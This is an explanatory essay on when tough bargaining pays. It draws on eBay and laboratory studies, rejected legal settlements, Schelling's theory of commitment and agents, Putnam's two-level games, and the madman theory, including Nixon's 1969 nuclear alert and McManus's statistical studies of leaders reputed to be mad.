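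People sometimes risk their own money to punish a hard bargainer. In *Driving a hard bargain is a balancing act*, Yola Engler and Lionel Page (2021) had participants exchange offers over how to split $10. A substantial number answered a very low opening offer with a counteroffer they thought the other person would refuse. Opening offers slightly below an equal split did not provoke this retaliation, and players seemed to regard them as a fair place to start.

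### Refusals on eBay

eBay lets buyers make offers below a seller's listed price, with up to three offers from each side in the period researchers have studied. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, examined more than 25 million of these negotiations and found that 45% ended in agreement. Many of the others probably had no price that suited both people, so the failure rate alone says little about lost opportunities.

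Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, tried to estimate how many possible deals failed, using the offers people made, accepted and rejected to put limits on what each side thought an item was worth. For one popular cell phone, buyers and sellers agreed 27.6% of the time, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8% of negotiations. At least 46% of the worthwhile deals therefore fell through. Across 36 products, the minimum share of worthwhile deals that failed ranged from 18% to 54%, with a median of 37%. These shares are higher than the 14% that failed under full matching in the factory experiment, even though these negotiations involved real goods and money.

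Sellers in the failed talks had hardly lowered their prices. Their lowest offer averaged 98% of the listed price, while the buyers' highest averaged 64%. Backus and colleagues found a similar pattern in negotiations that lasted until the buyer's third offer. Sellers who refused that offer had been coming down by about $2 per offer, compared with $7 for sellers who accepted it. The refused buyers had raised their offers slightly faster than those who got a deal. Still, a seller who values an item highly will both concede little and refuse more offers, so firmness may not have caused all of these failures.

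In *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2022) studied an especially clear form of toughness in 6.7 million eBay negotiations. They call a seller insistent if he or she answers the buyer's first offer by repeating the asking price. Only 1.3% of sellers who made a counteroffer did this. These insistent sellers reached agreement 9.6% of the time, compared with 32.3% for sellers who countered with a lower price.

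Even a small concession seems to make a sale more likely. Send and Serena compared insistent sellers only with those who gave up at most a fifth of the gap between the two offers. After adjusting for differences between buyers, sellers and items, they found that the insistent sellers still had almost two-thirds lower odds of a sale. They found no reliable difference in final prices, but they could compare prices with a market value for only 790 of the insistent sellers' negotiations, too few to rule out a substantial gain from insisting.

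Suppose a seller asks $90 and a buyer offers $70. A flexible seller might settle at $80, while an insistent one holds out for $90. At the agreement rates above, insisting is the better choice only if the seller could get more than about $76 for the item elsewhere. The true threshold may be lower, because sellers are more likely to insist when a buyer makes a very low offer, and those talks might have failed anyway.

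### Refusals that ended in court

Lawsuits offer a rare chance to see what a failed negotiation cost, because a judge, jury or arbitrator later decides the case. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) compared the awards in 2,054 cases with the settlement offers the parties had turned down. According to a summary by the mediator Jeff Trueman, plaintiffs did worse than the rejected offer in almost 60% of cases, losing about $40,000 on average, while defendants did worse in only about 25% but lost about $1.1 million on average.

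The two sides can't both be wrong to refuse in the same case, because an award can't be both lower than the defendant's offer and higher than what the plaintiff would have accepted. Their error rates can therefore be added, and in roughly 85% of the cases one side would have done better by taking the other's offer. Averaged over all cases, these mistakes cost defendants about $275,000 and plaintiffs about $24,000. A party can be right to refuse three times out of four and still lose heavily from refusing.

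These averages leave out what parties gained when refusing turned out well, so they don't show that refusal was a bad policy overall. The sample also contains only disputes that failed to settle, and most lawsuits do settle. Rejecting an offer isn't always a sign of toughness, since the offer may have been poor. Trueman notes that some lawyers would try the same cases again because they don't define success by the size of the award.

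### What toughness costs at the next deal

Winning a high price may hurt a seller later if she needs the buyer again. In the factory experiment, buyers who were angrier at the end or more convinced that the seller did not want a deal were less willing to negotiate with her again or recommend her to a friend. Buyers who had reached an agreement were more willing. These are correlations across all four groups, and nobody checked whether the buyers would have stayed away.

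*Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) argues that people keep a kind of emotional account of their dealings with each other. Profitable and unprofitable exchanges leave feelings that motivate people to settle scores. A buyer who felt cheated over the factory might drive a harder bargain next time, even in a deal that had nothing to do with factories.

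A small loss of repeat business could cancel the benefit of toughness. Suppose the tough seller closes 60% of her deals, for an expected gain of €9 million, about €1.3 million more than the matching seller. Suppose also that a satisfied buyer would return for a second deal worth an average of €7.7 million to her. If her toughness made that buyer about 16 percentage points less likely to return, she would lose her advantage over the matching seller.

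Researchers know less about whether people carry out hard-won deals properly, because most experiments end when the parties agree on terms. In the factory experiment, three buyers agreed to a price in the chat but didn't confirm it in the questionnaire. They may have changed their minds or ticked the wrong box, and they came from three different groups, so this doesn't suggest that toughness made buyers back out. But the risk is obvious when one party still has work to do after signing, as when an employer bargains a new hire down to the lowest salary they will accept and then depends on that person's effort.

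### When the risk pays

As in the house sale, a good outside option can make even a high failure rate worth accepting. If the factory seller's other offer were €20 million instead of €12 million, her surplus would be €1 million at the matched price and €7 million at the tough one. With the same agreement rates, her expected gain would be €2.2 million from toughness and less than €0.9 million from matching. The two strategies would have equal expected gains if the other offer were about €17.5 million. Send and Serena found that eBay sellers were more likely to insist on their price when bargaining with several buyers at once, which suggests that sellers follow this logic to some extent.

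It also helps to know that the other side can pay more. Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describe a computer program that learned to bargain by trial and error against simulated eBay users. As a seller, it rejected most first offers and was especially likely to reject generous ones, because a buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay the full price. The program sold more items than human sellers did, and at higher prices. As a buyer, according to *The Science of the Deal* (2022), it made lower first offers than human buyers and bargained longer.

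Those results show that sellers can be firm without losing sales if they are firm with the right buyers. Human sellers on eBay also tend to insist on their price when an offer is close to it, but they do the same when an offer is insultingly low, when they have much less reason to expect the buyer to come up. But the program's success depends on how well the simulation captured real buyers. It was trained on records that showed whether people had sent messages with their offers but not the content of those messages, so it could be wrong about why some buyers accepted and others left.

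Starting tough and then matching concessions is safer than staying tough for a seller who has a poor outside option and knows little about the buyer. In the factory experiment, buyers became less angry and less suspicious once the seller began to match their concessions. In the calculation above, this approach earned about as much as full matching, so the seller would probably need a somewhat better outside option, or a more patient buyer, to earn more with it.

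Tough bargainers may also lose fewer deals if they explain themselves. Mertes and colleagues found that buyers were more likely to leave when they doubted that an agreement was still welcome. The researchers suggest telling the other side that it is, although they did not test this advice. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied bargaining on eBay after the site let people attach messages to their offers. Sellers came to favor messages that fit earlier evidence that justifying a price by citing costs helps and that gushing friendliness can backfire. A seller who says she paid $75 for an item gives the buyer a reason for her firmness other than greed or a lack of interest in selling.

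## Does it help to be unable to give way?

The tough sellers in the experiments and on eBay could have lowered their prices at any time. A buyer who knows this has some reason to wait for a lower price, and a seller who thinks the buyer can pay more has some reason to wait too. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argued that a party can end the waiting on its own terms by making itself unable to concede and letting the other side see this.

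Schelling began with the puzzle of how two people settle on a price when both know the bargaining zone. Suppose the buyer and seller in the house sale know that it runs from $400,000 to $440,000. If the seller says she won't take less than $430,000, or the buyer says he can't pay more than $410,000, the other knows it isn't true. The zone doesn't determine where in it they should settle. One of them eventually concedes, but only because they expect the other person not to.

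A seller who truly can't concede leaves the buyer to accept her terms or lose the deal. Schelling compared her to a driver who speeds up until she can't stop. Once the other driver sees this, he has to give way, because only he can prevent the crash. A commitment is meant to leave the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance", the final opportunity to avoid an accident.

### What a commitment needs

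Suppose a seller has signed a contract to pay her brother $50,000 if she sells for less than $430,000. The contract can raise her price only if the buyer sees it, believes it, cannot undo it and has not already made a commitment of his own.

If the buyer doesn't know about the seller's contract, he will bargain as usual and she will have to refuse good offers. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and can bind themselves by signing. If their letters cross in the mail, each may be stuck with a price the other can't accept. Someone known to be unable to receive mail therefore has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't stop them from making their own.

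A seller can easily show a buyer a contract, but how believable a public vow is depends on how embarrassing it would be to break. Schelling thought vows worked better when they rested on a principle. A union will struggle to convince anyone that it can't accept a cent less than $2.07½, but it can stake its reputation on cost-of-living increases that bring pay to that figure. If it then gives way, it discredits the principle as well as losing the money.

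The contract with the brother is also easier to undo than it looks. He gets nothing if the sale falls through, so the buyer could offer him $2,000 to tear it up and threaten to walk away if he refuses. Schelling saw this weakness in most contractual commitments, and suggested betting with many people, which might make it too expensive to buy them all off. The buyer could also get around the contract by agreeing to pay $430,000 if the seller first spends $15,000 on the roof. She would then be left with $415,000 and owe her brother nothing.

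Even a perfect commitment is useless if the other side has committed first. If the buyer has already bound himself to pay no more than $410,000, the seller's contract only guarantees that there will be no sale.

People don't always take these requirements seriously. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which participants chose a minimum they would accept and how much it would cost them to back down from it. Their opponents conceded more when the cost was high enough to make backing down pointless, yet participants commonly chose a lower cost. Participants behaved the same whether or not they knew if the other side had already committed.

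### When both sides commit

Suppose the seller can commit to $430,000 and the buyer to $410,000, and each must decide whether to commit without knowing the other's choice. If neither commits, they split the difference at $420,000. The table lists the seller's surplus first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits to $410,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | $20,000, $20,000 | $10,000, $30,000 |
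| Seller commits to $430,000 | $30,000, $10,000 | $0, $0 |

The buyer and seller each do best by being the only one to commit. The seller should commit if she thinks the buyer is less than 50% likely to have done so. If each commits half the time, a quarter of sales fail and each gains $15,000 on average, $5,000 less than if neither could commit.

More extreme commitments make this much worse. If the two sides can commit to $439,000 and $401,000, someone who gives way to a committed opponent gains only $1,000, so that is all they risk by committing too. Committing is then the better choice unless the other side is more than 95% likely to have committed. If both sides commit 95% of the time, about 90% of sales fall through.

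Theorists disagree about how often commitment should lead to deadlock. Chlaß and Miettinen explain that when each side knows exactly how much the other would lose by backing down, and either can choose to back down, the models usually predict agreement every time, so commitment affects only how much each side gets. But in a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, where attempts to commit succeed or fail by chance, both sides try to commit to taking everything. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) models commitment as the result of the losses bargainers face if they concede, and predicts that bargainers who are familiar with each other will agree immediately.

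### Imitating an opponent that never yields

A bargainer may also benefit from pretending to be unable to concede. In 2000 the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled bargaining in which a few obstinate people refuse anything less than a fixed share, and nobody can tell at first who they are. If everyone else settled for a reasonable split, anyone who held out would look obstinate and get their way, so some ordinary people will copy the obstinate ones. When two imitators meet, each waits for the other to give in, and the delay leaves both worse off. Similar reasoning underlies the idea that a leader can gain by seeming irrational.

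Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested this model in the laboratory. Two players each named the share they wanted, and if the demands were incompatible, they repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Some players were computer programs that never gave in. People copied the programs' demands to look immovable, as the theory predicts, and some others opened with low demands that accommodated them. However, people made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts.

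Most negotiators can walk away, but these players couldn't. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) describes an experiment in which some players could. In it, 392 students in Norway and Denmark took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% each round. In some groups, each student had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that demanded 70% and rejected anything less. In some groups, either player could also end the talks, which gave each player a third of the sum at that point. The table shows how many students opened by demanding more than two-thirds.

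| | No exit | Exit worth a third |
|---|---|---|
| Some opponents were robots | About 45% | 13% |
| All opponents were human | 11% | 10% |

The exit removed the reason to copy the robots. Their demand left the other player with only 30%, so a student who believed an opponent would never budge could do better by taking a third and leaving. In the groups with robots, the average delay between human players fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

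But the exit didn't reduce the total money lost, because students used it too often, sometimes when they would have earned more by staying. In the groups with robots, the demands that made people leave at once averaged 65%. Accepting would have given them 35% on average, slightly more than the third they got by leaving. Heggedal and colleagues think a dislike of unfair splits explains most of this. A buyer with a decent alternative is therefore a poor target for a commitment, and may walk away even when accepting would leave him slightly better off.

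The bottom row suggests that obstinacy is hard to fake without a model to copy. Roughly 10% to 13% of the students seem to have been stubborn by nature, and kept making high demands even though opponents routinely rejected them. Hardly anyone imitated these students. The researchers' explanation is that the robots gave everyone the same idea of an immovable opponent, while people are stubborn in too many different ways. They also checked whether students bluffed only because they could pass as robots without being found out. In another version, students learned after each game whether they had faced a person or a robot, and they bluffed just as often.

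The robots also cost people money in games between two humans. When there was no exit, human pairs lost about 6 percentage points more of the sum if they knew that some opponents were robots.

### A minimum the other side can see

Chlaß and Miettinen let people make binding commitments. They had 288 students in Germany divide €12 in pairs. One student, the proposer, suggested a split, and the other, the responder, set a minimum. If the offer fell below that minimum, the responder got nothing and the proposer received €2.

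In the basic version, the proposer couldn't see the minimum. In a second version, the proposer saw it before making an offer, and the responder couldn't lower it. In a third, both students announced binding minimums at the same time. Everyone played 16 rounds against different opponents.

Schelling's logic implies that a responder with a visible minimum should demand €10, since a proposer who refuses gets only €2 anyway. No responder did so. Their average commitment was about €6.40, which was slightly more than half but still far above the minimums that responders set in secret, which had fallen to about €4 by the final rounds.

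Responders earned more when the proposer could see the minimum they had committed to accept. By the end, they were earning about €5.90 a round, compared with about €3.60 when the proposer couldn't see it. Proposers earned about the same in both versions. The responders' gain came mainly from deals that would otherwise have failed, since agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when the proposer could see the minimum.

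The students also mostly avoided committing to incompatible positions, which was Schelling's main worry. When both could commit, nearly all of them learned to demand €5 or €6, and by the end almost every pair reached agreement. Chlaß and Miettinen think the students held back partly because they expected greed to provoke retaliation and partly because they wanted to leave the other person some choice.

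This is the best laboratory result for commitment, and the conditions were unusually favorable. Binding oneself cost nothing and always worked, both players knew how much there was to divide, and half of €12 was an obvious amount to agree on. Two governments arguing over a border may disagree about what an equal split would be.

### Sending someone else

Few people can bind themselves by contract to hold firm, but many can send an agent, such as a lawyer, a diplomat or perhaps an AI. Schelling saw two ways this could help. The agent may have instructions that can't be changed in time, as when a buyer's board has authorized $410,000 and won't meet again for months. Or the agent may have its own reasons to be tough. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has to protect its reputation for future claims.

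In experiments, whether sending an agent helps depends heavily on what the other side knows about the agent. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it. Responders ended up with less when they sent an agent whom the proposer couldn't observe, because proposers assumed the agent would be more willing to accept a low offer. Chlaß and Miettinen report that sending an agent benefited either party when the other side could see the agent's incentives.

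Proposers also gained from using an agent in this experiment, even though the agent didn't bind them to anything. So a better result through an agent isn't by itself evidence that Schelling was right about commitment.

Agents can also be softer than the people they represent. Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* that when proposers had to hire agents from a competitive market, the other side received significantly better offers than when proposers made their own. They attribute the difference from earlier experiments to the agents' contracts and to how much power the other side had to reject an offer.

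Contracts matter because they determine what an agent gains or loses by holding out for a better deal. A real estate agent on a 3% commission earns only $300 more by raising the price from $415,000 to $425,000, but loses the whole $12,450 commission if the buyer leaves. Schelling noted that bargaining is less purely a contest over price when an agent's pay depends more on reaching a deal than on its terms.

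Agents also seem to make failure more common. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) suspected that face-to-face bargaining is so efficient in the laboratory, but breaks down so often elsewhere, because real negotiators usually represent somebody else. When they had agents do the bargaining, substantially more value was lost.

Firm instructions are especially risky when the person giving them doesn't know the other side's limit. Suppose the house seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $410,000 to $450,000. If she bargains flexibly and they always split the difference, she gains $15,000 on average. The table shows what happens if she instead gives her agent a minimum price that the buyer can see and the agent can't change, and the buyer pays exactly that minimum whenever it is within his limit.

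| Agent's minimum | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $420,000 | 75% | $15,000 |
| $425,000 | 62.5% | $15,625 |
| $430,000 | 50% | $15,000 |
| $440,000 | 25% | $10,000 |

Even the best possible instruction gains her only $625 on average, and more than a third of sales fail. If she knew the buyer's limit was exactly $430,000, she could set the minimum at $429,000 and gain $29,000 instead of $15,000.

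Giving an agent firm instructions therefore helps when the other side can see them, has no good alternative, hasn't already bound itself, and can clearly meet their terms. Instructions the other side can't see add nothing to the agent's bargaining power, and if any of the other conditions is missing, they mostly cause more negotiations to fail. If both sides give their agents firm instructions and no deal would satisfy both sets, the agents can't reach an agreement, even if the people who sent them would gladly have compromised.

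### Leaders who answer to voters

Political leaders are agents too, and their constituents can limit what they are able to sign. Schelling observed that American negotiators may have trouble holding any position if the president is free to accept whatever deal seems best. Their position is firmer if a law sets the limits and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it. Leaders can also create such limits by stirring up public opinion until even a small concession would bring accusations of appeasement.

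The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in a 1988 article on "two-level games". A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, voters and interest groups at another, and a deal has to be acceptable at both. The leader's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the deals that would win approval at home.

Suppose a government would cut a tariff by up to 20%, but its legislature will approve no more than 10%. A trading partner willing to settle for 8% can't get more than 10%, so the legislature's resistance has helped the government's negotiators. But if the partner needs at least 12%, there is no deal, although both governments would have accepted 15%. The government may also misjudge its legislature and sign an agreement that the legislature then rejects.

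Putnam, Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson tested the theory in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies of international negotiations. In these cases, leaders seldom tried to gain an advantage by deliberately limiting their own freedom to make concessions, and it seldom worked when they did. But case studies can't rule out that leaders sometimes got better terms because of constraints they didn't choose, such as a hostile legislature.

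Schelling's essay suggests some reasons why the tactic might disappoint. Tying one's hands means giving up flexibility that may be needed later. If only one leader answers to a public, foreign negotiators can insist on secret talks, so that this public doesn't know what the leader first demanded or later gave up. They can also broaden the talks until the result is hard to compare with the original demand, for instance by replacing part of a wage increase with fringe benefits.

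The other side can help a trapped leader find an excuse to concede. If a government has promised its voters that everyone will make "proportionate contributions", a foreign negotiator can point out that the phrase has several meanings and that a moderate concession fits one of them. Schelling added that the negotiator should not treat the concession as a great victory, because a leader who expects to look beaten won't make it.

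## Does a reputation for madness help a national leader?

Commitments, agents and voters can convince an opponent that a leader has no room to concede. The "madman theory" describes an easier method, in which the leader only has to seem mad enough to carry out a threat that would ruin both sides. Machiavelli recommended pretending to be mad in 1517, but the theory took its modern form in the late 1950s, when nuclear weapons had made many threats too destructive for a sane leader to carry out.

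In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a series of public lectures in Boston on the art of coercion. One of them, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), treated a threat as a game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has good reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome that doubt. The threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, or put up a forfeit, as the house seller did with her brother. He can also leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or he can appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler appeared irrational because he was.

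### How much madness a threat needs

Suppose one government demands a border province from another and threatens war. The target should give in if the harm from a war, multiplied by its estimate of the chance of an attack if it refuses, is greater than the harm from losing the province. If a war would be 50 times as bad as losing the province, the target should give in when it thinks that chance is above 2%. If a nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%, so a leader would need to seem only very slightly irrational for the threat to work.

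Ellsberg called another of the lectures "The Political Uses of Madness". The political scientist Roseanne McManus recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) that it described two kinds of madness that could make a threat believable. One is unpredictability, where the target thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the blackmailer will do any given thing. The other is abnormal aims, where the blackmailer calculates perfectly well but doesn't mind war or won't settle for less than total victory. Abnormal aims can push p close to 100%, enough to make a target give in even if it would have accepted a modest risk of war to keep the province.

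Schelling made a similar argument, with the examples of a fanatical anarchist and of mental patients who get their way by threatening to harm themselves. Neither he nor Ellsberg had much evidence from real governments. Ellsberg later told McManus that he meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, and he wrote in his memoirs that he never thought the strategy advisable for an American leader.

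Economic theorists have since found some support for the idea. McManus describes a 2015 model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo in which some leaders are truly crazy, meaning they make unreasonable offers and always pick the most aggressive option. A rational leader can sometimes get better terms by imitating them, much as students in the bargaining experiments copied the obstinate robots. But the result depends on that narrow definition of craziness and on the leader being able to pass for crazy.

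### Nixon's ultimatum to Hanoi

Richard Nixon gave the "madman theory" its name. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that he was uncontrollable when angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

Ellsberg doubted that Nixon got the idea from him. The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) trace it to Nixon's years as Dwight Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower believed he had helped end the Korean War in 1953 by sending China a nuclear warning through India's prime minister. When State Department officials searched their files for it in 1965, they found only vaguer signals. Burr and Kimball think China's leader, Mao Zedong, had much more important reasons for ending the war, so Nixon may have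 modeled his strategy on a threat that had not worked.

Nixon took office in January 1969 and hoped for an armistice in Vietnam on favorable terms by the end of the year. That spring and summer, the navy practiced laying mines in the Philippines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade of Haiphong, its main port. When this had no visible effect, Nixon sent word through a French intermediary that if there was no solution by November 1, he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". White House aides planned a campaign of mining and bombing, code-named Duck Hook. One version included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railroad lines.

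Nixon called off the campaign in October. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and that the generals hadn't shown the campaign would be decisive. Nixon also worried about launching it between two huge antiwar demonstrations. He instead ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert, which ran from October 13 to 30.

During the alert, the navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could and shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading for Haiphong. In the last four days, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska. Burr and Kimball (2002) explain in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* that the planners wanted Soviet leaders to notice all this without becoming alarmed. Nixon apparently hoped that worried Soviet leaders would press North Vietnam to be more cooperative, so the alert had to worry them enough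 to do this, but not so much that they put their own forces on alert.

The Soviet Union seems to have stayed calm during the 1969 nuclear alert. Its navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but on October 27 the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern and no mention of the alert in Soviet diplomacy or news media, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained afterwards that he couldn't judge whether the operation had succeeded because nobody had told him what it was for.

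Historians still disagree about the purpose of Nixon's October 1969 nuclear alert. State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. They thought Nixon might have wanted to put pressure on Hanoi or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China during the two countries' border dispute. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, treat it as a message about Vietnam. The best evidence for that is Haldeman's diary entry of October 17, which says that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had "signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese. If American generals and historians can't be sure what the signal meant, Soviet officials had little chance of reading it correctly.

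The alert Soviet observers could see also differed from the one Nixon had ordered. Sagan and Suri found that officials fought some of his orders, ignored some, and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked because it suited their organizations.

Nixon had no armistice by the end of 1969. He and Kissinger turned to withdrawing American troops gradually while strengthening South Vietnam's army. Burr and Kimball call that year's "Madman diplomacy" a failure. Nixon also let his November 1 deadline pass without taking the measures he had threatened, which probably made his next threat harder to believe. McManus cites a 2017 book by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

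### Why yield to someone who may attack anyway?

A leader whose threats are believed faces a different problem. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they also believe that they will be safe if they stop. When a threatening party can't credibly promise that yielding will end the matter, it has an assurance problem, which McManus and many other political scientists call a commitment problem. The more convincing a leader's madness is, the harder that promise may be to believe.

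In the border example, let q be the chance of an attack even if the target hands over the province. The expected loss from giving in is then C + q × W, and the target should give in only if p − q is greater than C ÷ W. So the target has to consider how much safer it would be after giving in, as well as how dangerous the leader is. In the table, the loss from giving up the province is 2 and the loss from war is 100.

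| How the target sees the leader | Attack if it refuses | Attack if it gives in | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 1% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous when defied | 5% | 0% | 5 | 2 |
| Dangerous all the time | 10% | 9% | 10 | 11 |

The target should give in only to the leader who is dangerous when defied. The leader who is dangerous all the time is twice as likely to attack a target that refuses, but wins no concessions, because giving in would make the target only slightly safer.

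The real difference may be larger, because the table assumes that giving up the province would not make a later war any worse for the target. Territory can matter militarily, so a target that concedes may have to fight the next war from a weaker position. McManus and Andrew Kydd modeled this in 2017. In their model, when a state could attack even after getting what it asked for, peaceful coercion could become harder if war was less damaging, because the target feared weakening itself by conceding. A target that sees war as inevitable may even prefer to fight immediately, before the leader grows stronger.

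### What happened to leaders with a reputation for madness

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) was the first large statistical test of the theory. McManus scored leaders' reputations for madness from how news reports described them, and separated slight reputations from strong ones. She then examined whether other leaders avoided starting military disputes with these leaders (general deterrence) and whether the other side resisted once a dispute had begun (crisis bargaining). A dispute could start with a threat, a show of force or fighting, and resisting meant answering in kind.

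The deterrence test had 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders in a given year, and the crisis test had 759 disputes. McManus found an error in one of the variables in *Crazy Like a Fox?* and replaced all the main results in a correction (2020). The table shows her corrected coefficients as rough percentages for an otherwise average case.

| | Average case | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
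|---|---|---|---|
| Another leader starts a dispute with this leader in a given year | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6% |
| The other side resists when this leader starts a dispute | 42% | 35% (difference could be chance) | 59% |
| This leader resists when another leader starts a dispute | 42% | 34% (difference could be chance) | 22% |

The deterrence result counts against the madman theory. Leaders with strong reputations for madness attracted far more challenges, although fear of what they might do should have deterred challengers. They were also less likely to fight back when challenged, which doesn't fit a reputation for being willing to do anything. One possible reason is that many of them faced coalitions, which a measure of two countries' relative strength doesn't capture.

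McManus repeated the analysis in more than 20 ways, for example by using only non-American news sources or leaving out quotations, and leaders with strong reputations for madness faced more challenges each time. But only about 300 of the observations involved a target with a strong reputation, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the result. Causation could also run the other way, because journalists may call a leader mad after other governments have started treating him as an enemy. McManus used reputations from the previous year and accounted for how many disputes each leader had recently started, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

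The finding that these leaders' own threats met more resistance is much less certain. It rests on roughly 15 disputes begun by a leader with a strong reputation. When McManus widened the definition of a strong reputation to the top 20% of scores, averaged the scores over five years, or left out quotations, she could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. It seems that a strong reputation didn't visibly help these leaders get their way, but the evidence that it hurt them in a crisis is weak.

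A slight reputation for madness helped in one situation: when the leader who started the dispute had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities, it made the other side less likely to resist. For a leader with 20% of the capabilities, the corrected coefficients imply resistance in about 18% of disputes, compared with 45% for a similar leader with no such reputation. That is a big effect to infer from so little data, since leaders with slight reputations started only about 90 of the disputes and were on the stronger side in many of them.

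The correction changed McManus's results on military strength much more than her other results. She had made an error in the variable for each pair's balance of capabilities, so she replaced her discussion of how relative power matters and revised parts of the introduction and conclusion to match.

McManus explains the corrected pattern with the assurance problem. Conceding to a powerful leader who seems mad looks pointless because he can come back and take more, while conceding to a weak one may be worthwhile to end the trouble he causes. This explanation fits her crisis results, in which a strong reputation for madness became more harmful as the leader's side became more powerful. It doesn't fit her deterrence results, in which a reputation for madness did more harm to leaders on the weaker side.

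### Mad about one thing or about everything

McManus's news scores can't distinguish a leader who is fanatical about one province from one who flies into rages, since journalists may call either one crazy. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, she argues that the difference matters a great deal. Leaders can seem mad because they want extreme things or because they ignore consequences. Either kind of madness can be limited to certain issues or provocations, or affect everything they do. She predicts how each combination affects a leader's bargaining and examines one case of each.

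| | Extreme aims, rationally pursued | Decisions that ignore consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to certain issues or provocations | Helpful: Adolf Hitler, 1938 | Possibly helpful: Nikita Khrushchev, 1958–59 |
| Affecting everything | Harmful: Saddam Hussein, before the 2003 invasion | Harmful: Muammar Qaddafi, 1980s |

A leader with one extreme aim is like the house seller who would really rather keep her childhood home than sell it cheaply. The other side expects a fight if it refuses and peace if it gives in, and this combination is the most likely to make it yield. An emotional leader is a little less persuasive because nobody can be sure that defiance will provoke him.

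In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called him "half mad", but after they met, he told the cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. British officials thought Hitler made rational decisions based on bizarre values. Britain and France gave way. Chamberlain was certain refusing would mean war, and Hitler had assured him that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. Chamberlain told colleagues that Hitler only wanted to unite Germans in one country.

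Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win support for the deal, and Britain had other reasons to avoid war. Still, McManus points out that Chamberlain thought his colleagues needed to hear that Hitler's ambitions were limited. The following March, Hitler occupied Prague, where few people were German, so he could not plausibly claim to be reuniting Germans with their country. Within weeks, Britain promised to defend Poland. Hitler had gained a great deal by appearing to have one extreme aim, but he couldn't keep up that appearance while pursuing others.

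Khrushchev struck many Western officials as a heavy drinker with a temper. During his first Berlin crisis, the British feared that he would react wildly and emotionally if provoked, so they leaned toward concessions. American officials thought the risk was real but smaller, and some suspected that he was acting. Eisenhower accepted the risk, and Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum.

A leader's reputation for madness depends partly on who is judging. British intelligence considered Saddam Hussein a rational calculator with an insatiable desire for power. Bill Clinton's administration thought it could contain him, but George W. Bush and his advisers concluded that he would always be a threat. Saddam let weapons inspectors return in late 2002, but Bush's officials didn't expect the concession to last, and the United States invaded a few months later. McManus also mentions the administration's interventionist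 views and the atmosphere after the September 11 attacks.

Ronald Reagan called Qaddafi "flaky", and an earlier State Department assessment had said that the Libyan leader might have gone insane. In 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin disco, American aircraft attacked Libyan military sites and a compound that included Qaddafi's home. McManus thinks officials hoped to kill him because they doubted that any bargain could restrain him. But he survived, and in the early 2000s he gave up terrorism and his weapons programs and got much better relations with the United States. He was evidently able to bargain, which suggests that his reputation had misled officials into thinking a deal was impossible.

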